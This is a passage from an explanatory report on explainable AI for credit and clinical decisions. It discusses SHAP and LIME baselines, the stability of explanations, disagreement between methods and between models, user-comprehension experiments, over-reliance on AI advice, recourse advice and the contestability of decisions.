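The choice can determine what an applicant learns. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a lender whose model adds 4 points of risk when an applicant has both a short credit history and high use of existing credit, but nothing for either alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. SHAP-style attribution splits the 4 points equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

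Measuring each factor's effect separately does not always solve the problem. If a model adds a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor appears to have no effect.

### The comparison behind an attribution

Two explanations can differ and both be correct because they compare the applicant with different people. The loan attributions so far used the average of all applicants. Suppose that the average approved applicant earns €60,000, owes €15,000, has four years in the job and scores 36, and that those who only just got approved average €42,000, €15,000, two years and a score of 21. The same model and the same refusal then produce three sets of attributions:

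| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −5 | −4 | −6 | −15 |
| Approved applicants | −15 | −2 | −6 | −23 |
| Barely approved applicants | −6 | −2 | 0 | −8 |

Years in the job is the main factor in the first row, and income is the main factor in the other two. In the last row, years in the job contributes nothing. All the numbers are calculated exactly from the formula.

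US lenders face this choice when they explain to applicants why they refused them credit. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official commentary on the rules gives two examples of acceptable comparison groups: all applicants, and applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A lender could truthfully name a different main reason depending on which example it followed. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison close to the approval line, since the letter should show where the application fell short of approval. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, allows any reference point among accepted applications, and its illustration uses a profile well inside the approved range.

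Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in simulated credit records. One applicant had a recent serious payment problem and was using 53% of their available credit. The payment problem contributed most to the low score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When the comparison group was instead passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use contributed most.

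Sarpong and Commey do not consider this dependence a defect, as long as whoever produces the explanation states the comparison and does not present the result as the only correct one. Without the comparison, an applicant who gets a list of reasons cannot tell which question the list answers.

### Repeated runs, small changes and retraining

Stability has a separate test for each thing that should not matter. For repeated runs, the tester explains the same case twice with the same model and compares the inputs at the top of each list:

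Distance = 1 − (number of inputs in both lists) / (number of inputs in either list)

The distance between two top-three lists is 0 if they contain the same inputs, 0.5 if they share two, and 1 if they share none. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a distance of 1 with German credit data. A model confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad risk. One run of SHAP listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the main reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant listed savings, the checking account and credit history.

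The runs differ because SHAP fills in missing inputs from a random sample of past cases. Hwang and colleagues used 100 such cases, as the official tutorials commonly do, and ran SHAP five times on each of five types of model and four datasets on income, credit and diabetes. The top-ranked inputs often changed, sometimes including the first, even when the model was confident in its prediction. A measure based on the size of the attributions can hide this, because small shifts can reorder inputs with similar attributions. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rate SHAP's stability at 4 out of 5 in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, but they mean stability under small changes to the input.

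Averaging several runs would help, but each run can be slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to produce one set of SHAP explanations for 9,000 applicants. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of typical cases takes less computation. This made the runs more alike, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data, so the gain in stability came partly from changing what applicants were compared with. For weighted sums and tree-based models, a program can calculate SHAP values exactly and avoid sampling errors. Anyone who relies on a single run for another kind of model should at least repeat it before acting on the top reason.

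For small changes to the input, the usual measure is the worst case:

Max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for any case y within distance r of x

The double bars stand for the overall size of the difference between the two lists of attributions. If the applicant's income varies by up to €1,000 and nothing else changes, the loan attributions move by at most 0.5. A good explanation can also have a large value if the model's output changes abruptly. Under the rule that doubles the weight on debt for incomes below €35,000, an applicant who owes €20,000 gains about 8 points when income rises from €34,900 to €35,100. An explanation that hardly changed would hide this jump.

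Changes in how a developer records the data can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact values of a numerical input with bands, as when a form asks for an age group instead of an age. The predicted category changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but in the most extreme condition, SHAP values changed greatly for 94% of cases although their category stayed the same. The sizes of the attributions changed while the most important input mostly stayed the same, the reverse of what Hwang and colleagues found. For LIME, rerunning the program changed the ranking more than the bands did. A single stability score therefore cannot summarize all of these tests.

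To test the effect of retraining, the tester trains the model again from a different random starting point and measures the distance between the old and new explanations with the same formula. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than SHAP's sampling on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones. A small lender with a thousand past loans would therefore mainly have to stabilise its model, while a large lender would mainly have to stabilise its explanation program.

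### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods applied to the same model disagree too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. What mattered to them was mostly which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, of which the simplest is:

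Feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

For the loan, LIME ranks the inputs in the order income, debt, years, and SHAP ranks them in the order years, income, debt. Their agreement, the share of top-ranked inputs they have in common, is 0 for the top input, 0.5 for the top two and 1 for all three.

The researchers then compared six methods on criminal-justice records, German credit data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants. The higher feature agreement on this data means little because each list contained five of only seven inputs, so two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average. On photographs,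 LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered (rank correlation 0.90), while two methods that score individual pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

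Two explanations can disagree and both be true, as LIME's and SHAP's are for the loan formula. Agreement is weak evidence of truth because, as Katakam argues, it favors methods that resemble each other. This weakens the case for consilience, the agreement check that Fresz and colleagues recommend. Disagreement also lets the lender choose which explanation to give. Shanklin and colleagues warn that providers can pick the one that is hardest to contest, and the applicant, who sees only that one, would not notice.

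### When equally accurate models disagree

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of explanation method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five types of model on 24 datasets. Four were built from decision trees and the fifth was logistic regression, a weighted sum that yields a probability. Their average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%. Thackshanaramana then compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models, using only the cases for which all five made the same prediction, about 68% of the total.

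In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In a follow-up analysis, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of the top three inputs. For some defendants in the COMPAS data, the main reason for a high-risk classification was prior convictions with a tree-based model and age with logistic regression.

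Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to what each type of model can represent. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree-based model can learn that two inputs matter only in combination. This is plausible, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weaker than Thackshanaramana suggests. The SHAP values were exact for the tree-based models but sampled for logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the calculation. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. In a control experiment, tree-based models trained from different random seeds agreed perfectly, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that randomness in training plays no role. A likelier reason is that these models use no randomness at their default settings, so each run produced the same model. Neural networks, which do start from random values, fell below the 0.5 threshold in 34.4% of comparisons with one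 another.

The practical advice is similar across studies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends comparing the attributions of similarly accurate models and reporting the spread, for example how often each input appears among the top few. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case:

R(x) = average rank correlation between the explanations of all pairs of models that agree on the prediction for x

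When four models had a score above 0.7, their explanations matched that of a fifth model 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. One COMPAS defendant scored 0.38, and Thackshanaramana would send such a case to a human reviewer instead of giving any model's explanation as the official reason.

The score requires several trained models, which a developer usually has while choosing one but an outside auditor may not. It also doesn't measure faithfulness. If the court's tool is the tree-based model, "mainly your prior convictions" can be an entirely faithful account of how it reached its output, despite a score of 0.38. The low score means that a different model with about the same accuracy would have classed the defendant the same way for different reasons. The defendant can therefore take the explanation as a fact about the tool, but not as a finding about what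 makes people reoffend.

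## Do people understand such explanations and decide better with them?

Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation. Even an explanation that describes the model accurately can be incomprehensible to its reader. Only readers can show whether they understand an explanation, so researchers study comprehensibility with surveys and experiments. Many experiments also measure whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI system's advice. On average, people who get explanations with the advice decide only slightly better than people who get the advice alone.

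### What makes an explanation comprehensible

Readers have limited time, but the shortest explanation is not always the clearest. "Years in job: −6" is hard to interpret on its own. More people could follow the same attribution written out as "You have been in your job for two years and the average applicant for four, which lowered your score by 6 points."

The inputs can also be hard to understand. "High revolving utilisation" is a brief reason for refusing a loan, but an applicant may not know that it means using much of their credit-card limit. Inputs that act together are even harder to understand, such as debt and income in the rule that doubles the weight on debt for low earners.

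An explanation also has to fit what its reader knows and needs to do. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that recommends changing a patient's medication dose and supports this with attributions such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. Those numbers could help a developer check the model, but a nurse wants to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient. They based their argument on existing theory, fieldwork with six home-care nurses and interviews with six AI experts. The fieldwork and interviews are evidence of what people say they need, but don't show whether people would decide better if they got it.

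### Feeling that one understands and passing a test

Researchers can ask people whether they understand an explanation or set them a task that requires understanding it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, describes both approaches. Questionnaires record how clear or satisfying people find an explanation, while objective measures include how accurately and quickly they complete a task.

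Asking people whether they understand an explanation and testing whether they do can give different results. The refused applicant may feel well informed by the three attributions and conclude that an average job tenure would have secured the loan. The score would still have been one point short of approval, and a tester who asked about this would discover the applicant's mistake.

Tests of understanding also differ in the tasks they involve. A tester can ask people to predict the model's output for a new case, such as an applicant who earns €50,000, owes €20,000 and has three years in the job (the score is 26, so the lender approves the loan). The tester can also ask them to predict how a particular change would affect the output, or to notice when the model is wrong. Noticing errors also requires knowledge of the world. For example, the loan formula gives no points for job tenure to a surgeon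 who changed hospitals last month, and readers can recognise this as a poor measure of risk only if they know something about surgeons' careers.

### Inputs that readers do not understand

Most explanations of decisions based on tables of data name the inputs that mattered. If readers do not know what an input means, no choice of explanation method will help them. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan refused because the applicant's income was below 40,000 and their "character" was too low. The explanation is short and may be perfectly faithful, but the applicant cannot tell what the lender measured as "character".

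Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to find such inputs before training a model, described in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. They drafted statements based on research into what users want to know and on earlier questionnaires about whole explanations. After six experts and two small focus groups of laypeople helped revise the statements and 89 people commented on them in a pilot study, 28 statements remained.

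The researchers then recruited 1,440 adults in six English-speaking countries. Each participant considered three of nine inputs from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol, debt and a personality score, and rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers used half of the participants' answers to group related statements and the other half to check whether the same groups appeared.

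The final scale has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones. One group of statements concerns the input's meaning and measurement, for example "I can understand the scale (units) of the feature." The other concerns its connection to the outcome, for example "I think that the feature is important for the outcome." The input's understandability score is the average of all the ratings.

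The two groups fitted the second half of the data much better than a single group. For numerical inputs, the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the structure implied was 0.034 with two groups and 0.185 with one (the usual limit is 0.08). Another measure of fit was 0.092, above its limit of 0.08. Rossberg and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size and the five-point answer scale.

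Participants gave their lowest average rating, 3.30, to the statement that they could easily understand how someone had assessed the categories. This suggests a weakness in explanations that use categories, so a letter that mentions "risk class C" should also explain how people end up in that class.

However, the scale has a flaw. Its second group includes the statement "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome," which remained in the final scale even though the researchers had decided, when a focus group suggested covering fairness, that it was unrelated to understanding. An objection like that of the person who asked SCHUFA what their flat had to do with their finances would therefore lower the criterion's understandability score. A lender should look at the two groups separately, because defining an input more clearly cannot make it fair.

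The scale also measures only what people believe they understand. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that confidence and prior knowledge may affect the ratings, and they did not compare the ratings with a comprehension test.

### Choosing inputs that people understand

Developers can use the scores to choose a model's inputs. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tried this in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) on two datasets, one for predicting whether telephone customers would leave their provider and one for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative inputs and another on the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme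 and a marker of kidney function.

Using the more understandable inputs reduced accuracy little, if at all. For smoking, the balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for smokers and non-smokers) was 75.5% with the understandable inputs and 75.4% with the most informative ones. Limiting the model to five inputs may have reduced accuracy more, since a model with all 24 averaged 83.1%. This comparison is only approximate because the researchers configured that model differently, but it suggests that training a model on few inputs to keep explanations short can lower accuracy more than choosing inputs that people understand.

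The researchers then generated SHAP explanations for both models, put them into the same sentence template, and showed them to members of the public. Sixty participants chose the explanation they understood better from each pair. They chose the version with understandable inputs an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and 71.5% for the smoking data. Another 59 participants rated each explanation separately on a scale from 10 to 50. The version with understandable inputs scored only 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, and neither difference was statistically significant.

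The two results are compatible, because people notice small differences more easily when they see two versions side by side. But a refused applicant receives only one letter, so the separate ratings are closer to real use. Neither task tested whether participants could answer questions about the model, so the evidence so far shows that people prefer explanations with familiar inputs, but not that these explanations help them understand the model better.

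### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

An older set of experiments did test what participants understood. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. All participants received the same predictions, but the model they saw had either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

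People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing when the model had badly mispriced an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. People can therefore understand how a model calculates its output and still miss a serious error in it.

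### Clinicians and a biased model

The most relevant experiment for medicine, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations protect professionals from a flawed model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each judged whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

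In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI. When clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

The problem was visible in these explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that weak bones are not a sign of pneumonia, so they had the expertise to verify the explanations, but this was not enough to make them reject the advice.

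Jabbour concluded that clinicians need better tools for explaining, in terms they can understand, why a model reached its output. This is one plausible reading of the results, because clinicians who see a highlighted area still have to work out what the model used it for. A sentence stating that the model had relied on bone density might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one. Either way, a hospital should not count on such explanations to catch a biased model, and should test the model for bias before clinicians use it.

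### What explanations add to AI advice

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake, and in which one group received AI advice with explanations. The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to a common scale:

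Effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy of the comparison group) / standard deviation of accuracy

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies between participants. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means an improvement of 5 points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, compared with no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
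| Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – only feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – only similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – only counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit came from the advice. Adding explanations had an effect of 0.09, or about one percentage point in the example above. Even this may be too high, because the effect was largest in the studies with the greatest risk of bias, such as those that did not clearly report how they assigned participants to groups. In the most reliable studies, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The differences between types of explanation were not significant either.

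The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies found better diagnostic performance with explainable AI. Most of the 34 compared clinicians' performance before and after they received help, or used similar measures. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. Such a comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI's answer.

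Another test is whether a person and an AI together perform better than the better of the two alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that the combination performed worse on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). They found that when people received explanations but never learned whether their answers were right, the combination performed clearly worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31.

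Haag's small gain and Berger's loss can both be true. Suppose people are right in 70% of cases on their own, 80% with the AI's advice, and 81% with advice and explanations, while the AI alone is right in 85%. Explanations then improve people's accuracy by one point but leave it four points below the AI's. A bank may still have reason to keep its loan officers, for example to hear objections, but it cannot justify having them review the AI's output by assuming that explanations will make the reviews accurate.

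### Why a convincing explanation can make decisions worse

Over-reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. It differs from trust, which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define as psychological confidence in a system. An explanation that increases trust helps only if people also remain able to reject bad advice. For a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan:

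Accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of advice that is right, f is the share of right advice the person follows, and r is the share of wrong advice the person rejects. For example, a loan officer might follow 90% of right advice and reject 50% of wrong advice. A persuasive explanation makes all advice more convincing, so it might raise f to 95% but lower r to 20%.

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with the persuasive explanation |
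|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 82% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 57.5% |

The explanation improves decisions when the AI is very accurate and harms them when it is less accurate. A supplier who tested it with a very accurate model would report a benefit. If the model later became less accurate, perhaps because the economy had changed, the same explanation would add to the harm caused by the model's errors.

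Expertise does not prevent over-reliance on AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made 24 classifications, first alone and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. Explanations can make over-reliance worse. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* discusses 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's competence. Three of them still reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were under time pressure.

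Explanations can also help people when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* examined how laypeople understand radiology reports, including cases that both the participant and the AI had initially got wrong. When participants saw the AI's explanation in these cases, their judgement shifted to the right answer. This may be because a flawed explanation can reveal that the AI's answer is wrong, if the reader can judge the explanation.

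This creates a risk for explanations written to sound sensible to professionals. Meske and colleagues want explanations to put contextual plausibility ahead of complete technical detail where appropriate, but they recognise that designers must then keep the explanations faithful. If the explanation for the biased model in the *JAMA* study had been a fluent medical argument for pneumonia instead of a highlighted bone, clinicians would have had even less reason to doubt the model.

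### Objections to the experiments

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments hardly resemble professional work. In the typical study that Berger and colleagues examined, participants had one session and no practice, completed about 30 cases and never learned whether their answers were right. A loan officer who uses the same system every day might learn when its explanations suggest an error.

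Berger and colleagues found some support for this. In studies that gave participants both explanations and feedback on the right answer, the combination of person and AI had an effect of 0.3, compared with −0.31 without feedback. But the evidence is thin, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback and the interval around the 0.3 estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between them could explain the result.

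Feedback is also hard to get in some high-risk domains. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Loan officers therefore work in conditions closer to those in the studies without feedback, where explanations did poorly. A bank could partly make up for this by training loan officers on old loans whose outcomes it knows.

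The objection about lay participants is weaker, because wrong advice also misled the clinicians in the *JAMA* study and the dermatologists. But their tasks were artificial, since nobody's health depended on the answers, and real responsibility might make people more careful.

Researchers have also tested a narrow range of explanations. Cau and Spano (2025) report in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* that most research has concentrated on explanations based on a model's inputs. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. That analysis rated interactive explanations, which adapt to the user, as the most helpful for making sense of a system, but few systems offered them. The poor average results may therefore reflect the kinds of explanation tested more than what explanations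 could achieve. However, an organisation that buys a feature-attribution tool today is buying the kind that researchers have tested most.

### Experiments that change one property at a time

Experiments that compare types of explanation reveal little about which properties matter. A counterfactual differs from a table of attributions in length, format, content and whether it suggests an action, so if one works better, the experiment does not show which difference was responsible. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task may matter more than its type. A counterfactual could help someone explore how a model behaves but distract someone who has to classify cases quickly.

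Some experiments isolate a property more closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of inputs and the visibility of the weights separately while keeping the predictions the same. Rossberg and colleagues varied how well people understood the inputs and kept the number of inputs and the sentence template fixed, but they had to train a different model for each version. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), with 136 participants, found that incorrect explanations affected both people's reliance on the AI and their joint performance with it.

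Together these results support requiring explanations to be comprehensible, but not treating comprehensibility as a substitute for checking the model or the decisions. They also support measuring comprehensibility with a task. The lender could show its refusal letter to people similar to its applicants and ask which of several changes would have led to approval. If most wrongly chose two more years in the job, the letter would need rewriting, even if they said it was clear.

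## When does an explanation let someone change or challenge a decision?

An applicant who understands why a lender refused a loan can use that knowledge in two ways. The first, recourse, means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one next time. The second, contestability, means being able to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Sometimes one explanation serves both purposes. "You would have received the loan with four years and four months in your job" is advice to stay longer for an applicant with two years in the job, but if the applicant has already worked there for five years, it is a sign of a mistake. Usually, however, recourse and contestability require different information.

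### The smallest change that would be enough

Recourse advice often comes from a search for a counterfactual explanation. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write the search like this:

Minimise c(x, x′) subject to L(x′) = 1

Here x is the applicant's current record, x′ is an altered record, and c is the cost of changing x to x′. L(x′) = 1 means the model's output for the altered record is an approval.

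The refused applicant scored 13 and needed 20. Dividing the missing 7 points by each weight gives the change that would be enough if nothing else changed:

| Input | Attribution | Calculation | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | 7 / 5 = 1.4 | €14,000 more |
| Debt | −4 | 7 / 4 = 1.75 | €17,500 less |
| Years in job | −6 | 7 / 3 = 2.33 | Two years and four months longer |

Combinations work too, such as €7,000 more income and €8,750 less debt.

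Which change is smallest depends on how the lender compares euros with years. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that most methods scale each input by how much it varies in the training data, and they consider the result somewhat arbitrary. If a year in the job counts as €5,000 of income at one lender, the raise counts as 2.8 years, so waiting 2.33 years is the smaller change. If a year counts as €10,000 at another lender, the raise counts as only 1.4 years and is the smaller change. The two lenders would give the same applicant different advice because their training data differ.

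Barocas and colleagues would rather measure how much money, time and effort a change would require of the applicant. This differs from person to person, and to estimate it a lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Advice meant to support people's autonomy would then intrude on their privacy. A lender can avoid this by offering several options and letting the applicant choose, but each additional option reveals more about the model.

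### Important factors and useful advice

Debt has the smallest attribution, but it may be the quickest input to change. An applicant with a car to sell might pay off €17,500 within weeks, but can't shorten the wait for two years and four months in the job. A letter that listed only the most important factor, job tenure, would leave out the debt.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measured how often this mismatch occurs. US lenders commonly send refused applicants a list of up to four factors with the highest attributions. The researchers generated such lists for models trained on three public credit datasets and checked whether changing any one listed factor could lead to approval, excluding impossible changes such as becoming younger. For a logistic regression model trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of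 the LIME lists contained no factor that the applicant could have changed on its own to get approved.

The attribution methods are only part of the problem. With this model, 22.2% of refused applicants could not have got approval through any possible change, and another 36.8% would have had to change several things at once. The remaining 41.0% could have got approval by changing a single factor, but only 22.7% received a SHAP list that included such a factor. Leaving out factors that nobody can change raised this to just 29.7%.

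Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by a different number:

Responsiveness of an input = share of the possible changes to that input that lead to approval

In one invented example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. Paying off one loan or all three would lead to approval, but paying off two would not, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0. In the loan formula, the applicant could reduce the debt to any amount between zero and €20,000, and amounts up to €2,500 lead to approval, so debt scores 1/8. The measure treats all possible changes as equally likely, so it does not estimate a real person's chance of success.

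Even a responsive factor can mislead if the letter omits how much and in which direction it must change. One of the models rejected an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. It would have approved another applicant, whose monthly income was 4,100, only if they had earned at least 581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would reward a lower income. This model was experimental, but it shows that developers need to check for such patterns.

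Cheon and colleagues suggest that when applicants can't make any change that would get them approved, a lender could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. This would prevent false hope, but it could hide grounds for a complaint. In another of their invented examples, a model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. A 62-year-old can't do anything to get that model's approval, but has good reason to want to know about the rule.

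### What the advice takes for granted

The €14,000 figure assumes that income can rise while everything else stays the same, but Barocas and colleagues point out that real actions often change several inputs. If the applicant takes a new job that pays €44,000, their time in the job falls to zero and they score 22 − 8 + 0 = 14, only one point more than before. A new job would have to pay €56,000. If they stay for another year instead, a raise to €38,000 is enough, because the extra year adds three points. An applicant whose letter mentions only income may not know that the lender counts time in the job, so useful advice also has to state what should not change.

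The advice must also be feasible and fit the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current job just to get a loan. The interest rate also matters, because an applicant who would accept only a low-interest loan would learn nothing useful from advice on how to get a high-interest one.

Finally, lenders regularly retrain their models, which can make the advice out of date. If this lender raises the approval line from 20 to 22 during a recession, it will again refuse an applicant who has just paid off €17,500. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model has changed. This would protect the applicant but leave the lender with loans that it now considers too risky. An expiry date on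 the promise would limit that risk, but it would help applicants less when the changes they need to make take years.

Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. König and colleagues imagine a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model favours applicants who have a master's degree and those who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches people to program, but anyone can fake GitHub activity with a tool that posts changes every day. If many rejected applicants do this, the activity will stop indicating skill. A retrained model will then ignore it, and people who followed the advice will be rejected again.

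A search for the smallest change to a record cannot distinguish these two pieces of advice. König and colleagues compare it with two methods that search for an action a, such as taking a degree, and take its side effects into account. Both choose the least costly action that meets a condition:

Causal recourse: P(model approves | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Improvement-focused recourse: P(person is qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

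Here, do(a) means the person carries out the action, and t is the required probability of success, for example 90%. Causal recourse would catch the problem with the new job, but it could still recommend faking GitHub activity. Improvement-focused recourse would not recommend this, because fake activity does not make anyone a better programmer. In the researchers' experiments, advice from the improvement-focused method stayed valid after retraining across a wide range of conditions, while advice from the other methods often did not. However, the method requires knowledge of what causes what. A lender may know that debt predicts missed payments without knowing how much safer a borrower becomes by paying it off.

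### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Recourse takes for granted that the refusal was right. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what someone who believes it was wrong would have to show. They define two standards of correctness:

Normatively correct decision: approve if y = 1, otherwise refuse

Epistemically correct decision: approve if P(y = 1 | x) > τ, otherwise refuse

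For a loan, y = 1 means the applicant would repay. P(y = 1 | x) is the true probability of repayment among people with the same data x, and τ is the threshold the lender chose. The actual decision relies on the model's estimate of that probability and on the data in the lender's file, and both can be wrong.

Suppose the lender approves applicants whose probability of repaying is above 90%. If 80% of people with this applicant's data would repay, a refusal is epistemically correct but still normatively incorrect for the four in five who would have repaid. If 93% would repay and the model's estimate is 86%, the refusal is also epistemically incorrect.

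Both standards come from the lender's own aims, so the lender cannot easily reject them when an applicant disputes a decision. "Normative" here does not mean morally right. A lender that learned from data shaped by discrimination could make decisions that are epistemically correct but unjust, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside.

They distinguish four levels of error, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

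| Level | What the person can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about this person | Neglected facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given this person's data | Wrong data, conflicting models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gives a wrong decision for some similar case | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | LIME |

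Errors at the lowest two levels do not justify reversing a decision, since most models make a mistake somewhere.

### What an explanation can prove

People spot errors by comparing an explanation with rules of thumb, such as that very similar people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and looked for refusals that a tiny change would reverse. One applicant was refused after asking for 1,344 but would have been approved after asking for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more should help. The researchers deliberately produced an extreme example by letting the tree grow without limits and choosing the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was right in 68% of cases, while approving everyone in these data would have been right in 70%.

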